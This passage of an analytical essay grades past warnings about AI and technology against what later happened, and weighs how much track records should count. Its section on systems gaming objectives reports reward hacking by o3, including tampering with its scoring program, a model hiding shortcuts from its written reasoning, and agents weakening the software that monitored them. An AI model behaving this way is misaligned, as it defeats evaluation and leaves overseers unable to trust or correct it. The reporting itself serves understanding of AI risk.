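OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company learned during those nine months. Its staff monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of using it for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software), but nobody seemed to be writing the code. They acknowledged that they would probably have missed a government or a skilled criminal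 group.

The warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm. Students published a similar model before OpenAI released the full version in November 2019, and no wave of abuse followed either release, so OpenAI's delay can't explain the lack of harm.

OpenAI predicted later developments more accurately. In August 2019, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". In November, Solaiman and colleagues added that somebody would eventually offer the public an easy way to produce synthetic text in bulk, making misuse possible for people with little skill. OpenAI launched such a service itself seven months later. By May 2025, the monitoring company NewsGuard had counted more than 1,200 unreliable news sites written largely by AI. This second warning was accurate, though fairly safe, since it gave no scale or date.

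### Nineteen scenarios from 2018

A year before GPT-2, 26 researchers from universities, companies and campaign groups published a much broader warning. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argued that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had previously required skilled people. One of the researchers, Peter Eckersley, had also co-written the 2009 paper on location records.

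Phishing was one of their main examples. A criminal can send the same crude email to a million people, or research one person and write a message they are likely to believe. The second method works better but takes far more labour, so criminals have to trade quantity against quality. Software that can do the research and writing removes much of that tradeoff.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, covers only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, and does not present its scenarios as definitive forecasts. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the horizon as "the next five to ten years". The table uses the longer period, so a scenario that has not happened remains undecided until February 2028.

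| Scenario | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing and impersonation | Fraudsters used a faked video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024 | Hit |
| Faster discovery of software flaws | AI helped to find most of the flaws recorded in 2026, and attackers use it too | Hit |
| More automated hacking | Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its Claude model against about 30 organisations in 2025 | Hit |
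| Floods of human-like traffic that block a website | No clear case of a deliberate attack | Open |
| Automated dealings with ransom victims | Extortionists have used AI to write demands and negotiate | Hit |
| Choosing victims by their wealth | An extortionist used AI to set ransoms from stolen financial records | Partial hit |
| Secretly corrupting AI models | Many demonstrations, few known victims | Open |
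| Copying a model by sending it many queries | AI companies have accused rivals of copying abilities this way | Partial hit |
| Terrorists adapting commercial robots | Drone bombings are common, but people usually steer the drones | Partial hit |
| Weapons that need little skill, such as self-aiming rifles | No known attack by an individual | Open |
| One attacker with many autonomous drones | No known attack | Open |
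| Swarms of cooperating robots | Armies have used small ones | Partial hit |
| Attacks that continue without a radio link | In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves to the target after losing contact | Hit |
| Automated state surveillance of dissent | China does this, partly with face recognition | Hit |
| Fake videos of national leaders | A 2022 fake showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender | Hit |
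| Disinformation tailored to each voter | No good evidence that it has worked | Open |
| Automatically finding influential people to target | Some attempts, little evidence of results | Open |
| Flooding the internet with noise | A pro-Russian network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 | Partial hit |
| Platforms ranking posts to steer users | X's feed shifted opinions, but nobody has shown that this was the aim | Open |

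Of the 19 scenarios in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), seven came true, five partly came true, and seven are still open. The forecasts were most accurate on computer crime, where attackers needed only software, and least accurate on attacks by individuals with robots. Autonomous weapons have spread mostly among armies, while terrorists still find simpler methods easier.

The scenarios were also easy to satisfy because most gave no scale. The report's short fictional stories did suggest a scale, but it was far beyond anything that has happened. In one, criminals use AI to create ransomware (software that locks people's files until they pay) that forces tens of millions of people to hand over €300 each.

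Much of the harm came later than people in the field expected. Brundage and colleagues cited a 2017 survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. As of February 2018, the researchers knew of no publicly documented case. One of the first came in 2019, when a British energy company lost about €220,000 to a caller who had apparently cloned an executive's voice.

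### Fake videos of women and of politicians

Brundage and colleagues described deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, mainly as a threat to political debate. They noted only in passing that people were already using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos.

In their 2018 paper *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that fake sex videos would humiliate people, mostly women, and that abusers would use them for blackmail and intimidation. They also warned that a well-timed fake could tip an election.

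The first warning proved accurate. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online. 96% were pornographic, and everyone shown in those was a woman. By 2023 schools in several countries were dealing with boys who had made fake nude pictures of classmates. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The United States made it a crime to publish such images of real people without their consent in May 2025, seven years after the warning.

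Fear about AI's effect on elections peaked in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding them. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, which it thought AI was amplifying, as the most severe risk of the next two years. In August, the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in a published debate, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact" the election, but that the size of the effect was unknown. This forecast can't be scored, because even a tiny effect would make it true.

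Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They argued that the hard part of spreading a lie is reaching people who will believe it, and AI only makes the lie easier to produce. They tested this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using every case that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024.

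Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which fakes made without AI were seven times as common in the American election as those made with it.

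The best-known case was a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the magician who made it needed 20 minutes and $1.

This review is limited because Kapoor and Narayanan were grading their own prediction and *WIRED* may have missed many cases. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although it began in September 2023. The cost of making a fake also doesn't measure how the fake affects viewers. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

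Still, there is no good evidence that deepfakes decided any major election in 2024. Laws and company pledges probably weren't the reason, since the review found much less impact than feared in every country it knew of, including those with few safeguards. For 2024, the warning was a false alarm and Kapoor and Narayanan's dismissal was correct. The technology has improved since. *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, April 2026) described a flood of fakes in that year's campaigns, while most state laws required only that campaigns disclose their use of AI.

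### More software flaws, and a smaller share exploited

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned that AI's growing ability to find flaws in software could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. It gave selected organisations early access to a new model so they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

The number of recorded flaws did surge, passing 100,000 for the year by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Specialists had underestimated the increase twice. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a mid-year forecast of about 66,000, already 46% above the original, and by September experts were projecting 96,000.

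Attacks have not grown nearly as fast. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared the number of flaws that attackers were newly known to be exploiting with the number published in the same period:

| Period | Newly exploited flaws as a share of published flaws |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.7% |
| First half of 2025 | 1.9% |
| First half of 2026 | 1.4% |

The middle figure comes from *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) by VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works. VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4% in November. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, since attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

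Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and published flaws by 45%, so the share exploited fell even though attackers exploited more flaws. Some of the fall may also reflect how organisations count flaws. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, notes that the Linux project began recording thousands of routine bug fixes as flaws in 2024.

Google's figures, which it compiles differently, are more worrying. It counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from about 11 to 18. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. In Garrity's data, the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. Google described one case in which a security firm's AI agent discovered a serious flaw in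 a widely used product. One group of hackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups followed within a week.

Brundage and colleagues were right in 2018 that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's warning was right. Garrity thinks the danger has been overhyped, and points out that attackers had exploited only one of the flaws from Anthropic's project. But defenders had a head start on those flaws, so the low number could equally be due to the project's success. Many attacks also come months or years after a flaw is published, so it is too early to judge the flaws of 2026.

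### Systems that game their objectives

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper concerned accidents rather than misuse, and one of the five problems it described was "reward hacking". Developers train many AI systems by giving them a score for doing well, and reward hacking happens when a system raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. The paper's example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, which it could do by switching off its camera instead of cleaning the room.

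Researchers had already seen small cases in simple simulations. Amodei and colleagues predicted that the problem could get worse as systems became more capable and their tasks more complicated, because complicated tasks would offer more ways to cheat and capable systems would be more likely to find them.

That has happened. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, sometimes by tampering with the program that measured its performance. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in under 1% of attempts. METR attributed the difference to the model being able to see exactly how its work would be scored in the first set.

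Training against such behaviour can also hide it. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model mentioned them much less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The same month, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them.

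The 2016 warning proved accurate. It described the mechanism correctly but did not specify the scale or date of the harm. So far, the harm has mostly been wasted work and some security incidents.

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) was low. METR reviewed that judgement in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm rather than because their training or the company's safeguards had made them safe. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. No catastrophe has happened since then, but this is only weak evidence that the risk was low, because even a 5% risk would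 usually pass without one.

### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

In September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of being automated by computers. Many people took this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could technically do. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine features of each job that seemed hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. They classed any occupation above 70% as high risk. They expected the automation to become possible over "perhaps a decade or two", but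 did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, which also depends on wages, laws and what customers want.

The method treated each occupation as a single unit. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked instead at the tasks individual workers reported doing. People with the same job title often do different things, including some that are hard to automate. They estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

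The 47% figure would have been badly wrong as a forecast of job losses by now, since American payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The paper's ranking of occupations by risk has a mixed record. Telemarketers, at 99%, have lost more than half their jobs, but the number of accountants, at 94%, grew over the following decade. Frey and Osborne also put writers and software developers, both at 4%, among the safest, but language models turned out to be especially good at writing and programming.

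More recent evidence on AI and employment is mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same jobs had been largely unaffected. That October, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. In December 2026 *Fortune* reported Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of American businesses used AI, so much of any effect may still be to come. Frey and Osborne's two-decade estimate runs to 2033 and can't be judged until then.

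In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wrongly predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and said that people should stop training them. AI now helps to read many scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton had considered only the reading of images, which is one part of a radiologist's job.

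### Abilities that seemed far away

Several prominent dismissals were about what AI would be able to do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", could ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models trained only on text were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When its organisers launched a prize in June 2024, they announced that progress towards human-level AI had stalled. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the original puzzles, so the organisers made a harder second version. OpenAI's models scored 3% on it in May 2025 and 95.8% in November 2026.

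The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test, and 100% when run with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

A low score on a new AI test is easily mistaken for a sign that scores will stay low. In early 2025, the best model answered 8% of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. The paper introducing the exam said that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. The best systems did reach about 50%, using tools such as web search. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

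The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems in a new test called FrontierMath and expected them to be beyond AI "for several years at least". About two years later AI was doing original research. In December 2026 Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. Tao was a leading expert in mathematics, but his forecast also depended on how quickly AI would improve.

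### Experts and superforecasters

These dismissals are easy to remember because they failed. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a fairer test, because its participants answered a fixed list of questions before anyone knew the results. The 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, the results of 38 of its 172 questions were known, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

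Four of these questions were about AI progress. The table shows how likely each group had thought the result that occurred:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
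| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave about two and a half times as much probability to what happened. The comparison covers only four questions, and they aren't independent because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them.

Both groups expected clean energy to advance faster than it did, so neither was too cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

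Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, but it would have failed on the AI questions, where the scores rose quickly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The organisers also checked whether the most accurate forecasters were more or less worried about human extinction. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither side of the argument over AI and extinction can therefore use the tournament to show that the better forecasters agree with it. But the accuracy scores combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, so they don't show whether the people who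 foresaw AI's progress were more worried about AI.

### The count

The 19 scenarios of 2018 and eight other warnings give 27 in all, along with seven dismissals.

| Outcome | Number | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 10 | Seven of the 2018 scenarios; growing problems from language models; sexual deepfakes; systems gaming their objectives |
| Partial hit | 5 | Five of the 2018 scenarios |
| False alarm | 3 | Misuse of GPT-2; deepfakes in the 2024 elections; the end of radiology as a career |
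| Warning still open | 9 | Seven of the 2018 scenarios; Anthropic's warning about software flaws; Frey and Osborne's jobs at risk |
| Correct dismissal | 2 | GPT-2 was not dangerous; no misinformation apocalypse in 2024 |
| Wrong dismissal | 4 | LeCun on learning from text; the ARC organisers on stalled progress; Tao on FrontierMath; the superforecasters on the Olympiad |
| Dismissal still open | 1 | Anthropic's judgement, which METR tentatively shared, that catastrophic risk from its models was low |

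The totals depend on how finely the claims are divided. If the 2018 report were counted as a single partial hit, the warnings would come to three hits, one partial hit, three false alarms and two still open. All four wrong dismissals were about what AI would be able to do, while both correct ones were about how much harm people would do with it.

The seven undecided scenarios from 2018 are floods of human-like web traffic, corrupted AI models, weapons that need little skill, lone attackers with many drones, disinformation tailored to each voter, automated targeting of influential people, and platforms that deliberately steer opinion. The ten-year period for these scenarios ends in February 2028. The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts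 put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

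## How much weight a track record can bear for AI

The share of past warnings that came true is only a starting estimate of how likely a new one is to be right. A regulator who hears a warning about AI still has to adjust that estimate to the particular case, then decide whether the resulting probability justifies acting.

### From a base rate to an estimate

Mazur's health warnings are the best available starting point because Lawless collected them before anyone knew how most would turn out. Of these warnings, 18 were true and 13 were false, so the odds that a similar warning is true are 1.38 to 1, a probability of 58%.

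Accounting for a feature of the new warning means multiplying the odds by the feature's likelihood ratio, which is how common the feature is among true warnings divided by how common it is among false alarms. If the feature is three times as common among true warnings, the odds become 1.38 × 3 ≈ 4.15 to 1, or a probability of about 81% that the warning is true. If it is three times as common among false alarms, the odds become 1.38 ÷ 3 = 0.46 to 1, or about 32%.

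These ratios of three are illustrative. Nobody has measured reliable ones for warnings about technology, and the highest ratio among the digital cases, 3.0 for data that somebody already held, rested on eight warnings. The starting estimate is uncertain too, and it affects the result a great deal:

| Starting estimate | Feature favours a true warning (×3) | Feature favours a false alarm (÷3) |
|---|---|---|
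| 74%, the top of the plausible range for Mazur's sample | 90% | 49% |
| 58%, Mazur's figure | 81% | 32% |
| 41%, the bottom of the range | 68% | 19% |
| 1%, an invented rare danger | 3% | 0.3% |

The last row shows why an extreme claim can remain improbable despite good evidence. A feature that raises the probability that an ordinary warning is right from 58% to 81% raises the probability of an extreme claim only from 1% to 3%.

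Multiplying the ratios for several features works only if each feature adds separate information. Suppose a warning comes from a university scientist and appears in a peer-reviewed journal, and each feature has a ratio of three. Multiplying the odds by nine gives a probability of 93%. But most university scientists publish in such journals, so the second feature adds little to the first, and the correct probability is probably not far above the 81% that one feature gives alone. Two of the features from the digital cases overlap in the same way, because nobody can misuse data before somebody holds it.

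### When to act on an improbable warning

A warning can deserve action even if it is probably false. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve a harm of 100. If the probability of the harm is p, the precaution saves 50p on average, so it pays when p is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The general rule is:

p > C ÷ (r × H)

Here C is the cost of the precaution, H is the size of the harm and r is the share of the harm that the precaution prevents.

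Now suppose the precaution is a ban that causes losses of 30, mostly benefits that people give up. It still halves a harm of 100, so the threshold is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. At 58% the ban is not quite worth it. At 81% it prevents an expected harm of 40.5, and at 32% only 16. The track record therefore matters a lot for this decision, but hardly at all for the less burdensome precaution, which is worth taking at all three probabilities.

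The rule assumes that the precaution works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some precautions against AI could backfire. For example, if governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, many products would depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. Suppose the cheap precaution has a 60% chance of halving the harm and a 40% chance of increasing it by a quarter. On average it prevents 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 25 = 20 units of harm instead of 50, so the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. If the chances are reversed, the threshold rises to 20%.

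*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert judgements can still inform decisions, in response to another objection, that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to use them. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. People who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice.

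The paper also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is only a partial answer, since someone can invent a figure of 10% as easily as one in a billion. Anyone applying the rule therefore needs some support for the figure first.

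### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

Anyone who acts on improbable dangers will act on many false alarms. Many people fear that the public will then ignore an accurate warning, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence about it comes from weather and disaster warnings.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested the effect on about 2,000 people in the UK. Participants played ten rounds, each representing a season. In every round they received 500 points, saw a forecast of how likely extreme weather was, and said how much they would pay for protection. For nine rounds, one group saw forecasts that often overstated the danger, and nearly half of its seasons had a false alarm, compared with 13% in the group with accurate forecasts.

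In the tenth round, people who had previously received accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points after a warning. Those who had seen many false alarms offered 305, about 8% less. Early false alarms reduced offers about as much as recent ones, which suggests that people did not regain their trust. But the probability in the forecast affected offers more than the history of false alarms did. A third group, which had often experienced extreme weather without a warning, offered more than the group with accurate forecasts, whether or not it received a warning in the last round.

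LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants followed the advice less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. Slightly reducing the false alarm rate did not significantly help, but adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and decision quality. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, suggests that people lose trust in a flat recommendation to act when nothing happens because it sounds more certain than it is.

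The findings from real disasters are mixed. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false tornado warnings did not predict whether people there took protective action. The survey relied on self-reports. Other research, described in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024), has linked high regional false-alarm rates to more deaths and injuries.

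Nautilus also describes Carnation, a town in Washington State below a large dam, where the dam's siren sounded by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. Yet the director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared. Reactions were also mixed in Hawaii after a false missile alert in 2018. Some people lost all trust in the agency, while others resolved to prepare for the next alert. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, advises agencies to explain their mistakes, because people who understand why an alarm was false usually keep responding.

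If these results apply to AI, people who raise a false alarm will lose some credibility, but not most of it, and they will lose less if they gave a probability. The comparison is uncertain, though. Tornado warnings come often and from one agency, and residents know within hours whether the tornado came. Warnings about AI come from many rival groups and can take decades to test.

Mackie also points out that a sound warning isn't wrong just because the danger fails to appear, just as fire insurance isn't wasted if the house doesn't burn down. That defence is fair only for people whose probabilities, over many warnings, match how often the dangers occur. Someone who gives ten dangers a 30% chance each should see about three of them happen.

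### Three ways of arguing from past alarms

Some people think past panics are a good reason to discount fears about AI. In a 2023 public debate, LeCun said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The economist Jeffrey Miron concludes in *Will AI Destroy the World?* that catastrophic predictions about technology "overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation".

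Several of Miron's examples don't support this. In 1977 the computer executive Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, and in 2007 Microsoft's chief executive said the iPhone had no chance of winning much of the market. Both underestimated a technology rather than warning of harm, and people worried about AI accuse sceptics of the same mistake. Miron's example of 1960s fears that automation would cause mass unemployment fits much better.

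CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that we should also expect exaggeration because frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, and companies and commentators have learned to exploit this. It warns that exaggerated fear leads to bad laws. But a true warning can be just as frightening as a false one, so a scary story's popularity tells us little about whether it is true.

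In 2024, after someone compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee, the blogger Scott Alexander objected to using past fears in this way. He argued that one fear that came to nothing shows only that some fears do, and that an opponent can reply with tobacco or leaded petrol, where people worried too little. To get further, a sceptic would need to show that people overreact more often than they underreact, and Alexander doubted that anyone had done so.

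The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

How someone found an example also matters. A sceptic who looks for failed alarms will find one whether 20% or 80% of all alarms are false, so finding one is almost no evidence of how common they are (the likelihood ratio is about 1). A case drawn at random would be slightly informative, and a random sample of cases much more so. Mazur's 58% comes from something closer to a random sample, and it doesn't strongly support either side.

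Others think past warnings were mostly right and that people ignored them. The *Late lessons* volumes contain many such cases. In 2025 the blogger algon33 went further and defended the alarms that sceptics mock. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory. Many of these warnings would be partial hits under the five-part rule, because they were right about the change but wrong about how much damage it would do.

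Algon33, a blogger, accepts that the benefits usually outweighed the harm, and also grades the warnings generously, for instance by claiming that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. These cases give sceptics a good reason to check their own examples, but they can't show that most alarms were right, because sceptics chose them for sounding silly.

The third position is that each warning has to be judged by its mechanism, meaning the steps by which the harm would happen. Alexander's objection leads to this position because it rules out most shortcuts. This position also best fits the digital cases. The false alarm about China's social credit system had the same general features as an accurate warning about location data, and only someone who had read the Chinese regulations could have told them apart.

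### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor use history more carefully than people who list old panics. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They mainly argue that AI will take effect slowly, because a better model changes little until somebody builds a product with it and people change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

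If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to notice and correct harms. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about machines escaping control than about people using AI for their own ends, which could increase inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the effects of an abnormal technology could also arrive gradually at first. The reply is logically sound, since a slow start is some evidence of a slow future but can't rule out a sudden change later. Each side can also find support in 2026, when AI proved new mathematical results while only a quarter of American businesses were using it.

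In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They found this strange, even though it helped their cause. If one product can change someone's view of where AI is going, that view probably had little evidence behind it.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Judging a new warning by a base rate requires deciding which past cases to compare it with. This is called the reference-class problem, and it is hard because every warning belongs to several classes. For example, a warning that AI will escape human control is a warning about information technology, a long-range forecast and a prediction of catastrophe. Each class has a different record, so people can choose the one that supports their view.

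Warnings about the misuse of AI closely resemble the historical cases. A criminal who uses a language model to write phishing emails has the same motive and victims as one who wrote them by hand, and many of the same defences work, such as email filters. The record of warnings about credit files, location data and face recognition is therefore a reasonable guide. It suggests that a warning of misuse deserves to be taken seriously when the misuse has already begun, but that it may well be wrong about the culprit and the scale.

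*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of extinction risk can't draw on historical data and rest on theory and expert judgement. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) finds that sceptics repeatedly assume the past will predict the future, and objects that more capable technology may bring bigger problems. That possibility is a reason to examine how such problems would arise, but it isn't evidence that they will be fatal.

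The record can also never include an extinction warning that came true, because nobody would survive to write it down. Suppose people on 1,000 planets build a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone on their planet. On the 900 planets that survive, historians record that the warning was a false alarm. If the chance were 90%, only 100 planets would survive, but their historians would record the same thing.

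A long list of failed doomsday prophecies is no reason to dismiss a new one, because anyone alive to count them would find that they had all failed, whether the risk had been high or low. Some philosophers argue that our survival is itself evidence that the risk was low, since more planets survive when it is. Others disagree, but the list of failed warnings adds nothing to that argument.

The lack of past extinction warnings that came true doesn't make a new one any more likely to be true either. Someone who predicts that the world will end next Tuesday gains no credibility from the fact that nobody could have recorded an earlier success. People can still study the parts of the warning that don't involve extinction, such as smaller accidents, near misses, and how AI systems behave when someone tries to correct them.

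Forecasting contests have a similar weakness. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, including about 3 percentage points from AI. But these forecasters can safely bet on survival, because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such probabilities have no sound basis. They compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out an impact. They think the true risk from misalignment may also be zero and that research could show whether it is, so governments should fund that research and measures that help whatever the answer. This is good advice, but rough probabilities can still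 be useful, since the 2% estimate was a good enough reason to keep watching the asteroid.

### When the warning comes from the company selling the product

In May 2026, LeCun said of warnings that AI will destroy jobs, "Don't listen to CEOs." He argued that they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful (Fortune, 2026). Companies could also gain if frightened governments wrote rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

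A speaker's interest is a good reason to ignore the speaker's word, but not to believe the opposite. How much a company's warning should change a listener's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the chance that the company would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that it would if the danger were not. If those chances are 90% and 60%, the ratio is 1.5, and a 58% estimate that the danger is real rises to 67%. If the company would give the warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 58%. The estimate would fall only if companies were more likely to warn of imaginary dangers than of real ones.

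OpenAI had the same commercial interest in both of its 2019 warnings, but the one about GPT-2 was a false alarm and the one about later models was accurate.

Evidence that outsiders can check counts for more than a chief executive's opinion, and so does an action that requires the company to give something up. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25% while continuing to develop AI. Their behaviour alone can't show whether they doubt these figures or believe them and think that rivals would build the technology anyway.

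People who dismiss warnings have interests too. A company that calls its own product safe hopes to sell more of it. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start a company developing an alternative to language models, so his dismissal deserves the same scrutiny as the warnings he criticises.

### Three current claims

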